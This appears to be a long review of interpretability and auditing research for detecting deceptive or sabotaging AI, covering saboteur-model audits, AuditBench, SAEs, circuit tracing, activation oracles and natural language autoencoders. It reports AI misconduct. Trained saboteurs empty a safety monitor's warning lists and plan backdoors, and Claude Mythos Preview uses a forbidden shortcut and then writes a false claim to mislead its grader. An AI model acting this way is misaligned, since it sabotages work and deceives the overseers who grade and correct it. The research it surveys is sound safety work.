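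Anthropic has cited its audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested such audits by training three versions of a Claude model to commit sabotage, such as deleting data, without training them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless models. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results.

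The auditor classified all five models correctly. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur had emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs. The agent's own reports identified only one saboteur. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but this evidence was obscured by the averages and summaries because all five models often misbehaved in milder ways.

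Even the human auditor missed some evidence. One saboteur, prompted with only the words "The next time I'm deployed", completed the sentence with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the company's audits would probably catch a model that did not try to hide its sabotage, but they leave open whether the audits would catch a model that tried to hide it.

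### How much a clean audit is worth

Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and their method finds such behaviours 58% of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench. If the method never raises a false alarm and they find nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour becomes

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

At the 22% success rate for AuditBench's hardest models, it falls only to about 8%.

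Both results are optimistic. AuditBench allowed ten guesses, and a grader who knew the answer picked out any correct one. When a model has no planted behaviour, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Nobody knows how often auditors find faults that arose naturally, either. A success rate measured on planted faults applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find.

### Listing every feature

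Another way to argue that nothing is wrong is to check all of the model's features. If researchers could list them all and none had to do with deception, they might conclude that the model does not deceive. Researchers call this enumerative safety. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between Nanda and sceptics of the field, discusses why it is so demanding. Even a participant who defended interpretability thought it would require explaining something like 99.9% of the model's performance.

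The list of features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds may be far from complete. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. SAEs may recover a larger or smaller share of the features in a real model, but nobody can check, because nobody knows a real model's true features.

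The descriptions may also leave out what matters. For example, some neurons fire on French text. One of the sceptics in the dialogue observed that a model may have many such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same job. One might have the value 3.1 on one French word and 4.7 on another, while the description "French" predicts 4 for both. The rest of the network would also receive the differences, −0.9 and 0.7, and might use them for something that has little to do with recognising French, but someone reading the list of descriptions would see only the harmless-looking entry "French".

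The features also fail to reproduce part of the activations. The sceptics estimated that an explanation capturing less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation could therefore seem nearly complete while covering only what GPT-3.5 could already do, and any danger that came with GPT-4's new abilities would be in the missing 2%.

The defender of interpretability found this compelling but had two replies. First, GPT-4 may be better mainly because it gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, in which case researchers could study those directly. Second, the replacement may cause some of the performance loss, since it puts the network into a state that never occurred in training. The first reply helps researchers explain a particular ability, but it is less helpful for ruling out deception, because they would first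 have to know where to look. The second is plausible, but a sceptic asked why anyone should blame the replacement rather than the explanation.

### Why Nanda does not expect high reliability

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and possibly the only one. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. He had accepted the argument that examiners should look inside a model because a sophisticated deceptive model can say whatever they want to hear, while faking its internal calculations would be much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recently made the case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped, for example, that it might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) instead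 of discovering them one at a time.

Nanda replies that people who make this argument judge the flaws of behavioural testing strictly but those of interpretability leniently. Superposition can spread an important feature across many neurons, the tools for recovering features make errors, and researchers may misread the features they recover. Researchers can find evidence of a deceptive mechanism, but showing that none exists is much harder. He asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. These problems would remain even if models never hid anything, and models may also come to conceal whatever people monitor.

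Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He does not expect any current method to offer this for systems much more intelligent than people. He holds this view with limited confidence because he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

Nanda instead proposes combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways. If two methods each miss 10% of deceptive models and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 1%, but if the same models fool both, they still miss 10%. Interpretability is valuable here because it draws on evidence other than what a model says in conversation. He also recommends behavioural methods, such as reading or editing the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and questioning many copies that can't coordinate their answers. For early dangerous systems, he would probably try monitoring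 that written reasoning before trying interpretability.

A reader of the essay asked about probes, citing Apollo Research, a safety organisation whose detector of strategic deception was supposedly 95–99% accurate. Nanda would be shocked if probes exceeded 99% in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. Even at 99% accuracy, most alarms can be false if deception is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are deceptive, and a probe correctly classifies 99% of the deceptive ones and 99% of the rest. It catches 99 deceptive conversations, misses one, and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Such a probe is useful to someone who can investigate the alarms, but it does not show that the model is free of deception.

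Another reader thought Nanda was asking for too much. This reader argued that a capable model that is close to sharing human aims will either help people make its successors safer or fake its loyalty while protecting its own goals. Examiners would then need to know only whether deception is common and rising or rare and falling, which does not require a list of every feature. This would make the problem easier if models do fall into these two groups, but it would not help with a model that only rarely deceives people, since that model would look much like a safe one.

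### One question and the whole network

The reader who objected to Gao's essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, thought the same difficulty applies to much narrower questions than whether a model is safe. Even the answer to a narrow question is certain only if nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it.

One of the AuditBench behaviours shows how this could happen. Suppose someone asks whether a model gives honest feedback on essays, and works out how it finds weaknesses and phrases its criticism. Their account may be correct for almost every user. But if the model has also learned to give only praise to Anthropic researchers, they would be wrong to conclude that its feedback is always honest, and their account would contain no sign of the exception.

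One reply is that people do not need certainty, and that a careful argument about the mechanism could still be far more reliable than behavioural tests. The reader already doubted this because of self-repair and negative heads. Another reader defended the ambitious aim by arguing that pragmatic methods often find a warning sign and then favour models that do not show it, which may just produce models that hide it better. Developers who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead. This is a good reason to want deeper understanding, but the objection remains because developers could correct one cause and overlook another.

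Someone replying to Nanda's essay suggested running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the other 0.1%, along with any deceptive mechanism in it. Another reader imagined building a new model only from parts that people understood. Both proposals bring back the construction criterion, with the advantage that nobody would have to prove anything about the parts left out.

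Nanda was not fully convinced. In an SAE's reconstruction, the exact values of the features can carry information that their descriptions leave out, so running the part that people think they understand might also run the hidden mechanism. Many rules of thumb that each make sense may also combine to produce something unexpected. He agreed that a stricter definition of understanding might deal with the first problem, but he mainly doubted whether anyone could reach 99.9%. In the 2023 dialogue, the interpretability defender's best example was a single attention head in GPT-2 that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words from earlier in the text. A broad description of this head accounted for 77% of its effect, and a more specific one for 30–40%.

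## Cost and coverage of interpretability as models grow

Researchers could only partly explain an attention head in GPT-2, a model from 2019. Companies have since released far larger models and often replace them within months. If explaining a model takes years, it may no longer be in use by the time researchers finish.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI, much like an MRI scan. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

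On this timeline, the scan would be ready five to ten years from 2025, between 2030 and 2035, which is at least three years after the systems it is meant to examine. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability, but even the whole lead is shorter than this delay. He added that partial progress still helps, because every advance lets researchers diagnose more problems.

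The pace of the field then matters more than a single finishing date. Researchers can measure it in at least three ways: the share of a model's behaviour they can explain, the labour and computing power each explanation takes, and the delay between a model's release and its study.

### From one skill to millions of features

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, July 2023) applied methods that had worked on GPT-2 small to Chinchilla, a model about 600 times larger, to study how it answers multiple-choice questions. The version of Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters scored 68% when it had to give the letter of the right answer. The version with 7 billion scored 26%, hardly better than guessing among four options, so the team could not have studied this skill in the smaller version.

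Researchers found that 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 components (5,120 attention heads and 80 feedforward layers) supply 80% of the direct push towards the right letter on multiple-choice questions. Some of these, the "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter beside the right answer and copy it into the output. Each head works with 128 dimensions, but the researchers could compress the part that matters into three without hurting performance on questions labelled A to D. The compressed version did worse when they replaced these labels with random capital letters. The heads seem to combine a general idea, such as "second item in a list", with something specific to the usual letters.

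These 45 components explain only the last step, in which Chinchilla turns an answer it has already found into a letter. Lieberum and colleagues did not study how it finds the answer, which requires most of the knowledge. They also called the work very labour-intensive and asked for more automation.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers study a model more broadly, because one dictionary covers whatever passes through a layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

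| Dictionary entries | Share dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger produced only about 11 times as many live features. Amodei says that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in this model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If the total is a billion, the features found cover about 3% of the concepts, or about 1% counting only live features, but both percentages depend on Amodei's guess.

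Some of the live features responded to deception or to security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since a model can represent the concept of lying even if it never lies.

The dead entries turned out to be largely an engineering problem. When Gao and colleagues trained their dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4, only 7% of them were dead. But their measurements also show how quickly the cost rises. The amount of text needed to finish training grew roughly as the size of the dictionary to the power 0.65, and the computation for each token grows in proportion to the size itself. The total therefore grows as

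(number of entries)^1.65.

For a single layer, a dictionary with a billion entries would be about 60 times larger than the team's and would take roughly 900 times as much computation to train. The team expects this trend to break eventually because each entry would have fewer and fewer training examples, and the computation needed would then rise even faster. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries for the same accuracy, and adding entries improved accuracy more slowly for those models.

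### Tracing the path from Dallas to Austin

A list of features does not show how they interact. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method called circuit tracing to find connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The method has five steps:

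1. Train a transcoder to stand in for the model's feedforward layers. Here it had 30 million features across all layers.
2. Run the prompt, keeping attention exactly as it was in the real model. Add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real layers.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. This gives a graph of features and the links between them.
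4. Remove the features and links that hardly matter, and group similar features by hand, such as several that concern Texas.
5. Suppress or activate a group in the real model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that does not go through Texas. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the step through Texas is real, because we would not expect this result if Claude had simply memorised the sentence.

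However, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published cases are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues stress that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They found that Claude chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line, but saw this in only about half the poems they examined. They could not tell whether Claude didn't plan the other rhymes or the transcoder missed the planning features.

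Because the second step holds attention fixed, the method cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude when World War II ended and gave it three dates to choose from. The graph linked the answer "B" to the "B" in the question but did not show how Claude had picked 1945. The newer method covers far more of a model than the one Lieberum's team used on Chinchilla, but it misses the behavior of attention heads, which the older method could partly explain.

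### What each explanation costs

According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced person can often spot the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand it overall in one or two hours. Tests in the real model take extra time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the total at a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words.

Suppose each graph takes two hours. A graph explains one word of output, so a 1,000-word reply would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, guessed in its 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. If 150 people did nothing else, they could trace about 150,000 words a year, less than two ordinary novels. At a success rate of one in four, they would find the explanation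 satisfying for fewer than 40,000 of those words.

Nobody needs an explanation of every word a model writes, just as biologists don't need to examine every cell in an animal. But biologists can usually assume that one liver cell is much like the next, whereas someone auditing a model for rare misbehaviour has to choose which words to trace and may not know where the misbehaviour would show. Anthropic concluded that tracing the thousands of words in which newer models reason would require improving both the method and the reading of its results. Researchers have started to automate the reading with software such as *ADAG*, which groups and describes the features in a graph.

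Interpretability tools also take a lot of computing power to build. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. It provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. DeepMind reported that it had trained more than a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data. The Gemma models total about 44 billion parameters, so the tools have more than 20 times as many parameters as the models they describe. DeepMind only had to train the tools once, however, and anyone can now use them. Researchers who do so don't have to find the features themselves, but they still have to explain what the model does with them.

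Researchers might save effort by reading only the most important part of a model. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize". A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these effects over many texts. If nudging the activations in a certain direction tends to make the word "Texas" more likely later, that direction stands for Texas.

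The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who work on the theory, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Gurnee's team found something similar in a band of Claude's intermediate layers. If a model does its deliberate reasoning there, researchers could learn a lot by reading a small part of the model. But by the same analogy, the lens would miss most of the model's processing, which happens elsewhere. So the lens covers the part that auditors probably most want to read, but it doesn't bring them much closer to covering the whole model.

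### Comparing the pace with capability

The table sets out the four studies that reported some measure of success.

| Model | What the study covered | Reported success | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Turning an answer into a letter | 80% of the direct push towards the right letter | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | One layer | At least 65% of the variation in activations | 11 weeks |
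| GPT-4 | One layer | As good as a model trained with 10% of the computing power | 15 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Single prompts | Satisfying insight for about a quarter | 5 months |

The success figures do not form a trend, because they measure different things. The drop from 80% in 2023 to a quarter in 2025 does not mean that researchers understood less, since the first figure covers one step of one skill and the second covers prompts of many kinds.

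The delays show no steady trend either. Gemma Scope 2 came out nine months after most of the Gemma 3 models. The shortest delays depend on access to the weights, which let Anthropic's researchers study Claude 3 Sonnet straight away. Simple methods can be faster still. Anthropic subtracted the direction associated with being under evaluation from Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model. Nobody has finished a thorough study of any of these models, so the delay for one is unknown.

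Capability has a clearer scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

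The share of prompts that circuit tracing can explain does not seem to have risen comparably, but nobody knows how many percentage points would match a 16-fold increase in task length. A model that works on longer tasks might repeat the same mechanisms over more steps, in which case the old explanations would still apply. It might also have acquired mechanisms that no earlier model had, as Chinchilla did when it learned to answer multiple-choice questions by letter.

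The share of a model's concepts that researchers understand can fall even as they learn more. Suppose they know 30 million of a model's billion concepts, and a year later know 60 million of the 4 billion in its successor. They know twice as many concepts, but their coverage has dropped from 3% to 1.5%. This is progress if they want to know how language models work in general. But if they want to know whether the new model is safe to release, the concern is the 98.5% of its concepts that they have not examined.

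### How hard it is to find a circuit

Faster computers may not close the gap, because some versions of the search for circuits are computationally hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed this for multilayer perceptrons, the same simple kind of network that ARC used for its estimates.

One interpretability question is whether a network contains a circuit, of at most a given size, that can produce the network's output for a given input on its own. Trying every possible circuit would answer it, but each component added to the network doubles the number of possible circuits. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone can be combined into about 2 × 10⁴³ circuits.

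Adolfi and colleagues proved that this question is NP-hard. A fast method that always answered it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as school timetabling, that people have tried to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still. Many of the circuit questions they studied remain hard even if the network has few layers, the circuit is small, or a circuit close to the smallest is good enough.

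These results concern the worst case. Mathematicians typically prove hardness by designing networks in which finding the smallest circuit amounts to solving a problem already known to be hard. Training may rarely or never produce such networks. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-hard, yet engineers who check chip designs routinely do it for formulas with millions of variables, because those formulas have enough structure for good programs to exploit. Trained networks may have such structure too, but the proofs do not settle whether they do.

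The difficulty of finding a circuit also depends on how strict the requirements are. Adolfi's team showed that there is a fast way to find a circuit that works and contains at least one part it cannot do without. Suppose a network of 1,000 parts produces the right output when intact but not when every part is removed. If a researcher removes the parts in a fixed order, one of the removals must break the behaviour. The researcher can find such a part in about ten tests by testing the network with half the parts gone, then repeatedly halving the range in which the break must lie. The circuit that remains just before the break works, but it may contain hundreds of idle parts, in which case it would fail the minimality condition that Wang's team set for GPT-2.

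Researchers can therefore find useful circuits in large models without solving the hard problem. Lieberum and colleagues found their 45 components by ranking each one's direct effect, without searching through combinations. But researchers cannot expect a fast, general way to prove that they have found the smallest circuit. This limit matters mainly to someone who has to certify a repair as well as make it.

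### What could widen the gap

New kinds of model can make existing tools less useful. FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator from August 2024, turns random noise into a picture over a few steps. *DifFRACT* (2026), published nearly two years later, still describes circuit analysis of this kind of model as unexplored. To trace circuits in FLUX, its researchers had to build transcoders that account for the model's current step. They also held attention fixed for each prompt, so their work shares the main limitation of circuit tracing, which is that it can't explain how the model computes attention.

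Models may also write out less of their reasoning. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a model called Coconut to feed its activations back into itself instead of writing out some steps. If such designs spread, developers would lose an easily read source of evidence and would have to rely on interpretability instead.

Written reasoning is already an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic also gave Claude a hard calculation with a hint about the answer, and found that it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to invent the steps. The Jacobian lens might reveal hidden reasoning that uses concepts with names, but it would be less helpful with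 anything a model cannot readily put into words.

Interpretability is needed more when models can recognise tests, because their good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence. This also makes it tempting to rely on interpretability too heavily. Amodei compares it to a hidden exam that checks whether training has worked. If developers trained a model to produce reassuring readings, or checked the readings too often during a single training run, the model could end up passing the exam with the fault still there. Developers who follow his advice can therefore use even a good interpretability tool only sparingly on each model.

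### What could narrow it

Different models may have enough in common for an explanation of one to help with the next. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers found very similar two-step circuits for the Dallas question in Claude Haiku and in Llama 3.1 8B, which a different company trained. Larger models may also reuse concepts more. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. If the same features for "small" and "opposite" work in English, French and Chinese, researchers need only one explanation where they might have needed three.

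This evidence is encouraging but thin. The Dallas question is one of the field's best-understood examples, and researchers first presented it because their method worked on it. They do not know whether two models would also match on the three-quarters of prompts that the method could not explain. In the case of Chinchilla's letters, by contrast, a larger model had a skill that its smaller relative lacked.

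Tools do spread faster than they used to. In May 2025, two months after publishing its study of Haiku, Anthropic released software for tracing circuits in open models. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, then worked together to replicate and extend the research, and published their results on the website Neuronpedia. By February 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had applied the approach to models that take in both pictures and text.

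Goodfire adds that a field with so few people has plenty of room to grow. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but the point is fair. However, it mostly concerns how much work each explanation takes. More researchers with better software could trace many more prompts and still get no insight from most of them, unless someone also finds a way to explain attention and the corrections that make up for the transcoder's errors.

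### Anthropic's target and an open bet

Anthropic has less than 15 months left to reach its goal, even if "by 2027" means by the end of that year. On 1 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". He added that auditors would need new techniques, such as interpretability, to keep up, as Axios reports.

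Hubinger gave his own view in a single post, not an official assessment. But his work lets him see closely how well the audits perform, and he described the techniques they need as still to come. That casts doubt on whether the method will soon detect most problems reliably. People outside the company will have difficulty judging whether the company reaches the goal, because Amodei did not say how to count a model's problems.

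Eliezer Yudkowsky has posed a question on the forecasting site Manifold about whether, by the end of 2026, researchers will have found a useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar in AI and cognitive science in 2006. This test of progress has little to do with coverage, because one such discovery would be enough and familiar features would not count, even in the millions.

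Most of the well-known findings look too familiar to qualify. People knew long before 2006 that a question can be answered in two steps and that a writer can choose a rhyme before writing the line. Global workspace theory dates from the 1980s. A better candidate may be the discovery, which Goodfire mentions, that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. The mathematics is old, but nobody seems to have expected a program trained on text to add this way, and forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether that makes the pattern unfamiliar.

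The way researchers study models may also explain why so many findings look familiar. They usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it and giving it a short label, and they use the Jacobian lens to find concepts that a model could put into words. If language models also use methods that nobody has a name for, researchers who work this way will tend to overlook them, however many features they find.

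## Automated explainers and networks trained to be readable

A field of perhaps 150 people cannot interpret models as fast as companies release them. Most work on this problem follows one of two proposals. One is to have AI systems write the explanations, in the hope that the explainers improve along with the models. The other is to train models whose internals are easier to read.

### Describing one neuron at a time

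In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the model that completes the sentence about Mary and John. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives some texts on which a neuron is highly active, with the activation at each word, and proposes a short explanation, such as "dates".
2. GPT-4 receives the explanation and some text, without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron is at each word on a scale from 0 to 10.
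3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0.

The table shows how this would work for an imaginary neuron and two competing explanations.

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "dates" | Predicted from "dates and numbers that look like dates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March | 8 | 10 | 10 |
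| 11 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| lunch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.11 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Score | | 0.73 | 0.98 |

GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons this way, but only about one explanation in 300 scored 0.8 or more. Researchers later used the same procedure to label the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and these features can number in the millions.

The score measures whether an explanation predicts when a neuron is active, but not how the rest of the network uses that activity. Paulo and Belrose found that a model stops working properly when it has to run on such descriptions. Someone with a question about a model also still has to work out which of the millions of labels are relevant.

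### Asking questions about an activation

It would be easier to put the question directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine, called the target. Its prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark is a placeholder for an activation from the target. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the target's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at that place:

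new *h* = *h* + |*h*| × *v*/|*v*|

The fraction keeps the direction of *v* but gives it the same length as *h*, so that it neither overwhelms the oracle nor is too weak to affect it.

The team trained its oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and many required the oracle to give the words just before or after the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

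The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, the target hints at a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another secret it scored 59% against 52%. The secret did not appear in the target's input, so the oracle could not have copied it from there. But the best prompt-only method, writing "The secret is..." and letting the target finish, still beat the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

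These oracles were trained on the ordinary version of each model, before anyone planted a secret in it. Auditors of a commercial model may have no clean version to train an oracle on, because unwanted behaviour can develop gradually.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published oracles on more realistic tasks and got much worse results. Nearly half of the answers in one test were too vague to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but absurd. For example, when the target model was working on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the target was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

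Even a correct answer may not show that the oracle has found anything beyond the text. Much of its training consists of recovering nearby words, so it can reconstruct the text and answer from that. To test this, Jakkli's team had the target process identical phrases after a complete problem and after one with a vital fact missing. If the oracle had detected the target's confusion, its answers should have differed. They agreed in 53 of 54 cases, and the oracle never identified the missing fact. When asked which number the target was about to give as the answer to a sum, it answered 10 both when the right answer was 138 and when it was −8,369.

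The team acknowledges that it may have used the oracles badly. It also suggests that they did better on planted secrets because planting a secret may add a strong, constant signal to a model's activations. Oracles do seem good at detecting such signals. When the team nudged a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Nanda, improved the oracles' training in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). Another model splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second half that is hard to answer from the words of the first. This and other changes raised the score on the team's own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The new oracles are less vague but still invent things frequently. The team also found that the old oracles had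 looked worse at detecting flattery than they were, because they tended to answer "No" to everything. On one such task, they were right 50% of the time, but they gave "Yes" a higher probability in a random case where it was correct than in a random case where it wasn't 83% of the time.

### Turning an activation into text and back

An oracle's training needs questions with known answers, and for most of what goes on inside a model nobody knows the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which train together:

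1. The verbalizer receives an activation from the target and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor receives only these paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation.
3. A program measures the error. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to small errors and adjusts the reconstructor to make them smaller still.

The score is the fraction of the variation in activations that survives the trip through English:

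1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

The NLAs that Anthropic trained on three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while their scores rose. The team prevented this by first training the verbalizer on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be attending to at that point. To check whether the later text contained a private code, the researchers paraphrased it, shuffled it and translated it into French. The reconstructor did nearly as well, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

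Anthropic has used NLAs to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian speaker well before the reply began, and before anything in the message pointed to Russia. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a shortcut the task forbade, and then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task, an aim the model had not mentioned in its output.

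NLAs also did well in the auditing game with the hidden objective. AI agents using an NLA worked out, without access to the training data, that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible, and SAEs did not help. The result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained the information in the incriminating documents. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not what connected them.

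### Fluent and false

NLA descriptions contain false statements at a substantial rate, which stays about the same throughout training. Given a text on Korean history, an NLA may name a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme are more reliable than those about its details, and that statements which recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes. The researchers could check these statements only because they had the text, and nobody has an equivalent record of what a model believes or intends, which is what auditors most want to know.

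A good reconstruction score does not establish that the claims in a description are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which a model tried to pick out the true description of an activation. The model chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives were descriptions of other activations. When the alternatives were fluent and differed from the true description only in one to four false claims, it chose correctly between 56% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A description can therefore be good for telling activations apart but poor evidence for any particular claim it contains.

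*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with the experiment that swapped Texas for California inside Claude, which tests what an activation does. Suppose a description reads "Texas, which the model will use to find the capital". The reconstructor may need only the word "Texas", in which case the rest of the description could be false without lowering the score.

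Researchers can test an NLA in the stronger way by editing a description and feeding the change back into the model. In one test, Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions to activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The rhyme then changed to "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

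Researchers have tried several ways to make the descriptions more truthful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, have the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that would fit a description, and report that this slows the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true statements about the text. When they applied it throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague, so they applied it only at the end. They also found that longer training made some descriptions less useful to an auditor even as reconstruction improved. For example, clues to how a model was solving a maths problem became rarer after the early stages, perhaps because other details help the reconstructor more.

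The most discouraging result comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether these tools help predict a model's behaviour. An AI agent read a conversation with a model, then predicted the effects of many changes to it. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agent's predictions were no better when it had an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

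The tools' descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. The NLA's descriptions stated the link explicitly for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. The test puts tools that read one activation at a time at a disadvantage, and the researchers did not let the agent intervene in the model. Still, predicting behaviour on new inputs is close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding, and by that measure the descriptions added nothing to a careful reading of the conversation.

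### Agents that do the research

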